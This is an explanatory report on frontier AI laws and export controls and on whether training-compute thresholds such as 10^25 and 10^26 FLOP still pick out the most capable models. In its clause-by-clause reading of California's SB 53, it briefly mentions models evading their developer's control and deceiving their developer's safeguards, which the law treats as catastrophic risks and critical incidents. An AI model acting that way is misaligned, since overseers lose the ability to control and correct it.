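# Frontier AI rules and their assumptions about computing power, model access and the number of developers

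## Which frontier AI rules exist, and what do they take for granted?

Frontier AI rules are laws, executive orders and export controls that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models, the companies that build them, or the chips those companies need. The European Union and three American states have such laws, and the US federal government has tried several measures of its own since 2023. The laws require much the same things: a safety plan, an assessment of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, reports of serious incidents, and protection against theft. Defining who must comply is harder, and the laws do it using methods that depend on facts about the technology that can change after the laws pass.

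The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. No agreed test of capability exists, so legislators have mostly used training compute as a proxy, because developers can count it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into creating a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Laws write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. None of the thresholds below include inference compute, which is the operations that go into running the finished model for its users.

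Estimating training compute takes two numbers. A language model consists of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts its training text. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations on the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust it. Hence the usual approximation:

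training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. One example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Its developer would have to use about 130 times as much compute to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 1,300 times as much to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. Another model in the guidelines has less than a sixth as many parameters but took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

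A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it achieved. The European Commission accepts either method within a 30% margin of error. Deciding which operations to count is harder. Under the European guidelines, a developer that generates private synthetic training data must count the operations that produced it, including those used for samples it discarded. It need not count the operations used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data, so two careful lawyers could reach different totals for the same model.

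A developer can release an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Under controlled access, the developer instead keeps the parameters and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then refuse a customer, monitor what customers do, and withdraw the model if necessary.

### The rules and their triggers

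The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the main compute thresholds and the most elaborate test for deciding which models are covered. Its strictest tier for general-purpose models applies to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer may argue that its model is an exception, and that the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties, but not from the duties in this tier.

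The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026), but the consolidated text of that date, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has the 10^25 presumption. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) had already reported in April that experts and EU governments were pressing for an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

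California was the first American state to adopt frontier AI rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, which the legislative archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

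New York adopted the same approach, but only after amending its law. As first introduced in the New York State Senate, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute had cost more than $100 million, and separately covered models made by distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the replacement text, drops both the cost test and the distillation provision. A revenue test also replaced a compute-based test for "large" developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

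Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's two figures. Its duties take effect in stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three state laws face some federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

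US federal rules have been less stable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set the American threshold at 10^26 operations by requiring reports to the government on models trained with more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion rule, which put worldwide licence requirements on advanced chips and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, also controlled exports of advanced models' weights. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of a new chip rule summarised in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

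Chip export controls are older than any of these laws and have remained in place through two changes of policy. Before November 2026, exporters of advanced chips needed licences to ship to about 40 countries, and to ship anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China and certain other states, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds five countries and covers remote use. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

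That unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the trigger corresponds to about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750. At half their peak speed, the rate the European guidelines use in their examples, 750 H100s would need about ten months to perform 10^25 operations and more than eight years to perform 10^26. The export rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than anyone would choose for a training run at the states' threshold.

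Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the most recent federal instrument. It selects models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities rather than by computing power, and developers' participation is voluntary.

| Rule | What triggers the duties | Figure | Status in December 2026 | Source |
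|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, which the law presumes above a compute threshold; or designation by the Commission | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Training compute; more duties above a revenue line | 10^26 operations; $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
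| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027, in its amended form | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | State disclosure and whistleblower duties from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute, or the capacity of a computing cluster | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No longer in force since January 2025 | Federal Register |
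| AI Diffusion rule | Export of advanced chips to any country; export of unpublished model weights above a compute threshold | 10^26 operations, for weights | Never enforced; rescission effective 19 November 2026 | Holland & Knight |
| US chip export controls | Chip performance, destination and customer; now also remote access through data centres | 12 million units of total processing performance, for remote access | Interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, open for comment into January 2027 | National Law Review |
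| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capability | No compute figure | Signed 2 June 2026; voluntary for developers | Federal Register |

### Four assumptions

Here, an assumption is a factual claim that must be true for a rule to reach the right targets or for an authority to be able to enforce it. These rules rely on different combinations of four assumptions.

Every compute threshold assumes that the models trained with the most computing operations are roughly the most capable. The drafters knew this was an approximation. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the European threshold, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and provides for the threshold to change as algorithms improve. The practical case for using compute is that a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test, and that a single figure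 avoids arguments about which benchmarks count.

The chip controls depend most on the assumption that compute is scarce and visible. A licence requirement has little effect if buyers can get equivalent chips elsewhere, or if sellers cannot tell who ends up using them. Either condition can fail without the other. Computing power might become plentiful but remain concentrated in a few well-documented data centres, or it might stay scarce while smugglers and shell companies hide where it goes. The threshold laws rely on a weaker form of visibility. Under the European guidelines, a developer must estimate its total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The reasoning is that a developer will know about a run of that size in advance, since it takes months of planning and a reserved block of chips.

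A third assumption is that developers control access to their models. Rules that require a developer to keep reducing risk after release, or to give the government a model before others get it, make full sense only if the developer controls access. The EU's systemic-risk duties last for a model's whole lifecycle and also apply to open-weight models, even though developers cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

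Finally, the rules assume that there are few developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk, though this might change. The assumption is implicit in the New York State Senate text, which splits the costs of the state's new oversight office among the large frontier developers. This presupposes a small number of solvent companies that the office can identify.

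### Reading SB 53 clause by clause

California's law is worth reading closely because New York and Illinois adopted much of its wording. Most of the law's factual assumptions are in its definitions.

The Act first defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. This definition depends on none of the four assumptions, but it is far too broad for regulation because it would cover many small, harmless models.

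The Act defines a "frontier model" by compute alone, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This definition rests on the assumption that compute tracks capability. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside it, whatever the model can do, and the Act gives no official the power to designate it. Because the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not inference compute, the definition also rests on the assumption that a model's abilities come from the compute used to train it and depend little on how long it runs on a problem.

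A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. Because the definition includes intention, duties can start before a training run ends, which is workable if large runs are deliberate and costly. The Act relies on compute being visible, chiefly to the developer, and gives California no way to measure the compute used in a training run. The legislature seems to have seen this gap, since the annual review of definitions it ordered must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

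The same definition has an odd consequence for people who modify other people's models. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it for a trivial sum. The new version still looks like a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. Yet the company did not itself use 10^26 operations, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. As long as the original developer controls access, this hardly matters, since that developer answers for every version in circulation. Once the weights are public, a frontier model can exist in altered form with no frontier developer responsible for the alteration. (The European guidelines deal with modifiers separately and can make one a provider in its own right if it spends more than a third of the original training compute.)

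The next tier is the "large frontier developer", a frontier developer whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This tier assumes that developers are few and that those at the frontier have substantial sales. A laboratory funded by investors could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still fall below the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large ones.

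The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. These criteria don't depend on how the model was trained, but the definition covers only frontier models, so it still relies on the compute assumption. The whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of the company's smaller models. That chapter depends on compute only to identify the employer.

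Under the Act, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers both open-weight release and controlled access. The developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys the model, which assumes that the developer controls release. The report must include any general restrictions on how people may use the model. A developer that controls access can enforce these restrictions by closing accounts, but with open weights they are only terms in a licence.

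Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets their own capability thresholds and describes how they respond when a model crosses one. The Act therefore does address capability directly, but only for developers that already qualify by compute and revenue. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which assumes outright that access is controlled. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, and the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The spread of open weights weakens this duty less than most, because the duty concerns what happens inside the company. It does assume a small number of companies, since the agency could not otherwise read the summaries with any care.

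The assumption about access matters most for incident reporting. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model's use of deception against its own developer's safeguards. A developer that controls access to its model can look for such incidents in its usage logs, but one that has published the weights may have to learn of them from the news. The clause on stolen weights also serves no purpose for a published model, because the weights are already public.

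In the text that AGORA reproduces, the legislature finds that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### Three ways a rule can fail

Under-inclusion means that a rule misses models it was meant to cover. SB 53 would be under-inclusive if a developer found a way to reach dangerous capabilities with 10^25 operations, or if a small firm distilled them from someone else's model. Over-inclusion means that a rule covers models it was not meant to cover. A fixed threshold becomes more over-inclusive as chips get cheaper, because training runs that were once exceptional become routine and their developers take on duties meant for the leaders of the field.

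A rule can become unenforceable even when its definition still describes exactly the right models. The authority may be unable to find the people who trained them, or the duty may no longer have any effect because the weights are already on a hundred thousand hard drives. The authority may also have too few staff to supervise all the developers if their number grows.

An assumption can fail in more than one of these ways at once. If compute stops tracking capability, a threshold of 10^26 operations may exclude a dangerous model trained with less compute and include a weak one trained with more. Changing the threshold, the usual remedy, then reduces one error but worsens the other. Raising it exempts more models of both kinds, and lowering it covers more of both. If the rule can no longer be enforced, changing the threshold will usually not help.

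## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

For a compute threshold to work, the models above it only have to be more capable, on the whole, than those below it. The American and European thresholds would have met this test fairly well until about 2024. Evidence from 2026, most of it from one company, suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses models at or near the frontier.

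### The case for counting operations

The scientific argument rests on regularities known as scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen, a quantity called loss. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose, provided that the developer balanced model size and data sensibly:

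loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). This pattern held over many orders of magnitude of compute, and models that predicted text better also tended to do better on tasks nobody had trained them for. Anyone who knew the size of a training run could therefore guess roughly how good the model would be.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using training compute in regulation because it tracks capability, is known in advance, and can in principle be checked by an outsider. A compute threshold also separates developers by how much they spend. An Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $110 million. Hardly any university or start-up spends that much on one model,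 so a threshold at that level leaves them out without a separate exemption. Researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, also defended thresholds as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones from about a year earlier, and developers were finding ways to improve a model after its main training run. At the time, defenders of thresholds could reasonably answer that the best models of any given year were still among the largest, even if an old, large model might lose to a new, small one.

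That answer became weaker in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released that February, disappointed many people. GPT-5 followed in the summer, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported estimates by the research group Epoch AI that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Had GPT-5 kept to the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 operations. Transformer attributed the drop to a temporary shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs, so this could still have been a pause. The evidence for the drop also rested on outside estimates, which turned out to be less reliable than they seemed.

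### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and on 4 December 2026 they published the most direct evidence yet against the 10^26 line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many of them far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

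*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread on the disclosure, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic had left out the part of training that grew. California's definition of a "frontier model" in SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning. Most of the year's Claude models still do not meet that definition, and the law did not require a transparency report before Anthropic released them.

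"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the important models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread who estimates training compute from public clues, noted that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest model families, having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guesses that the models below the threshold include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If he is right, the threshold still catches the best models but misses those just behind them. Anthropic would also remain a "frontier developer", since one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. The state could therefore still identify the company, but much of what it sells would fall outside the duties that apply to each model.

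Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models began with a training run of about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now halves his estimate of the hardware involved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Outsiders had overestimated training compute before. Anthropic told one writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a correction reproduced by Willison (2025). An error of a factor of three is tolerable in a chart of long-run trends, but it makes an estimate useless for deciding whether a law covers a model when the law's threshold falls well within the margin of error.

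The disclosure covers only one developer. Other leading laboratories keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their data. A less efficient rival might train equally good models with well over 10^26 operations. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower, which McCandlish expects to affect it more than most developers, so he did not make the statement to escape regulation.

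### What METR found inside the company

A month earlier METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, had reached a related conclusion from Anthropic's internal records. It had staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

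METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The trend in scores across successive models, including unreleased ones, was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering interviews and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

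The cause of the speed-up matters for thresholds. METR was confident that it was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", in a passage that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes. METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research, with a good deal of uncertainty.

METR found that training compute did not start growing faster when capabilities did. It did not find that compute had stopped contributing to progress. Suppose, for illustration, that growth in compute used to supply half of the company's progress and better methods the other half. If total progress doubles while compute contributes the same amount, the contribution of better methods must triple, and compute's share falls from half to a quarter. Compute still matters in this case, but it is a weaker indicator of which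 model is ahead.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the finding's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When the analysis includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models, and its team was not unanimous.

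Most of these doubts are about the size of the speed-up and don't affect the conclusion about compute. The redactions are a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The removed material included the estimates of algorithmic progress, so readers must take METR's word on the point where a legislator would most want numbers. Anthropic's December disclosure provides one of those numbers, which is consistent with METR's account.

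### The falling cost of a given capability

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers keep improving it through better model designs, cleaner data, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

A compute threshold does not capture such gains, as an early case shows. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5 × 10^23 operations. In 2022 the same laboratory trained Chinchilla, with a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as many tokens, using about 6 × 10^23. Chinchilla was clearly better with nearly the same compute, because the researchers had learned how to divide that compute better between parameters and tokens.

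*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A 2024 study from the same line of research found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that first took C operations takes C / g^t after t years. The arithmetic for a capability that first took 10^26 operations is as follows.

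| Years later | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that once required training at the American threshold would need less than the European threshold, which is ten times lower, after about 15 months. At threefold a year, this would take about 25 months. New York's law takes effect about a year after the governor first signed it, so at the sixfold rate most of that tenfold drop would happen in between.

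The true rate could be higher than either estimate. Such estimates depend on guesses about how much compute each model took, and Anthropic has now said that the guesses about its own models were too high. If outsiders overestimated compute for recent models by more than for older ones, they have underestimated the gain in efficiency. AI's growing role in research also suggests a higher rate. If efficiency improved at twice its old pace on a logarithmic scale, one year would bring two years' gains, and a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.8 × 10^24 a year later. METR measured benchmark scores and did not publish a figure for efficiency, so this is only a bound.

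Whether the decay is a problem depends on what a rule is for. The leading developers benefit from the same discoveries as everyone else, so if they also keep enlarging their training runs, they stay above a fixed threshold, and the models that fall below it match only what the leaders could do a year or two before. A rule meant to follow the leaders still works in that case. But SB 53 is partly aimed at specific dangers, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. A model that can give such help is no less dangerous once newer models overtake it. A fixed threshold therefore gets worse at covering such models every year, at whatever rate efficiency improves.

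In a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argued that if falling costs from better pretraining were the only change, policymakers could keep up by regularly updating the compute threshold. Its main concern was that training itself had changed, so that different kinds of computing operations no longer added similar amounts of capability.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

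In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps that led to good results more likely. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so it hardly mattered how a law treated the rest.

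The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the added training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and judged that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

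Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence, because the before and after scores come from the same model in training. It scored 10% on a school mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, using about a fifth of the compute of its pretraining.

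Later figures also show a mismatch between capability gains and training compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Growth in the industry's best score on the capabilities index almost doubled around April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. This timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another, and that one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

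California's law counts operations used in reinforcement learning, but gives them the same weight as any others. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and adds a tenth as many for reasoning training, the total rises only to 5.5 × 10^25, even though the model may have gone from failing half the problems on a mathematics test to failing almost none.

This problem may partly resolve itself. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute catches up in about five months. After that, it can grow no faster than the developer's total supply of chips, and models with a great deal of reinforcement learning will have large compute totals. Reinforcement learning added the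 most capability for its compute while the method was new. It also works only on a strong pretrained model, which itself takes a lot of compute. Still, Anthropic's compute figures include reinforcement learning, and most of its 2026 models remained below the 10^26 threshold.

### Compute spent when the model runs

The thresholds leave out inference compute, so they miss part of what makes an agent capable. An agent can work for hours, trying approaches, running code and correcting its mistakes, and it gets further if its user pays for more tokens. The omission is harmless for a chatbot that gives short answers.

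In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how much more agents can do when they are allowed more tokens. Most evaluations stop an agent at a fixed token limit, but AISI raised the limit step by step on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics and health care. It summarised the hacking results as an "80% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. At the frontier, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

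Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking problems only when they had a budget of 10 million tokens or more. In a longer exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. Some failures that had looked like limits of the models were therefore due to the test's token budget.

These amounts are tiny compared with a training threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so processing 50 million tokens on a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, or one two-millionth of 10^26, leaving aside the extra computation for long contexts. A user can therefore increase the length of task a model can complete sevenfold with a negligible amount of computation relative to the developer's training total. The user decides whether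 to do this, perhaps months after the developer has classified the model and published its safety report. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, software that lets a Claude model use files and other programs and makes it a much better programmer with no further training.

More inference helps only on some tasks. On a test of medical conversations, every model AISI examined levelled off within its usual budget. The gains were largest where an agent could check its own work, as it can with code or an exploit. Extra inference is therefore less of a concern for medical advice than for cyberattacks, which are one of the dangers SB 53 names.

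Inference compute distorts the ranking of models less than it distorts judgements about how dangerous any one of them is. AISI found that newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones, so a larger budget widened the gap between them. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range of budgets. The best models would therefore still rank highest if every model had a large budget. But when budgets differ, a model well below the training threshold, run at length by a patient and well-funded user, can outperform a model above the threshold that is run on a small budget. No training threshold, however low, can account for these differences in how models are used.

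### Which operations count

Even if compute predicted capability perfectly, adding up the compute would still be a problem. The European and Californian rules add it up differently, and some of the differences are large enough to move a model across a threshold.

Recital 111 of the European Act counts computation across all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's list of activities is shorter and leaves out synthetic data.

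Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, used to take very little compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI, which calls this an extreme case. A training run of 9 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold, but adding synthetic data in the same proportion would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. Some newer uses are even harder to classify. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had other models generate whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes, which could be considered either data or software.

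Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported a 2024 claim by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its answers. The European guidelines leave the training of such a parent model out of the smaller model's total, even though it would be the most compute-intensive contribution to the smaller model's abilities. The exclusion is sensible because otherwise every descendant of a large model, even a very weak one, would inherit its full count. But it also creates a loophole, since developers can use a large model to improve a smaller one without counting the large model's training.

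Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, are a similar case. Epoch AI considered the compute they use to be entirely missing from current metrics. Recital 111 is probably worded broadly enough to include it, but a developer could dispute this.

Developers often continue training an existing model and release the result under a new version number. California's rule adds the compute used for each modification to the model's earlier total. A model that starts at 6 × 10^25 operations and receives three updates of 1.5 × 10^25 each reaches 1.05 × 10^26 with the third, so it becomes a frontier model at what may be its least significant release. A developer that instead trains a better model from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations stays below the threshold.

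The compute total is less clear when a developer trains two models separately and merges them by averaging their parameters. If each took 6 × 10^25 operations, the sum is over California's threshold, but the statute refers to "the original training run" in the singular, so a lawyer could defend counting either one run or both. Under the European recital, both runs seem to count because both were meant to improve the final model.

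Both laws also count every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, and a chip can perform at least twice as many 8-bit operations each second as 16-bit ones. The unit in the American chip controls does account for the size of the numbers. Part of the confusion over Claude's training compute comes from uncertainty about which size Anthropic used. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training for the Opus models, and one way he now reconciles his estimate with Anthropic's figure is to suppose that the company used 16-bit numbers.

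Honest developers near a threshold will mostly resolve these questions by erring toward a higher count. The ambiguity helps developers who have a reason to stay below the threshold. As more frontier models are trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, more developers will be close enough to the American threshold for the counting method to determine whether their models cross it.

### The threshold as a first filter

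Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an easy first filter for choosing which models to evaluate, not as a measure of danger, and a first filter can be crude if a better test follows. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI reached a similar position. Developers allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is roughly comparable across companies. Epoch AI also expected new capabilities to keep appearing first where developers use the most compute.

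This reply is stronger when the filter includes too many models than when it includes too few, because the next test can release a harmless model but is never applied to one the filter missed. A first filter should therefore be set low, and there should be another way to cover models it misses. The European Act does both to some degree, because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models. If most of the 2026 Claude models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which Anthropic's statement allows but does not establish, the European presumption still covers them. California does neither, because its law uses compute as the definition as well as the filter, so the first-filter argument does not defend it.

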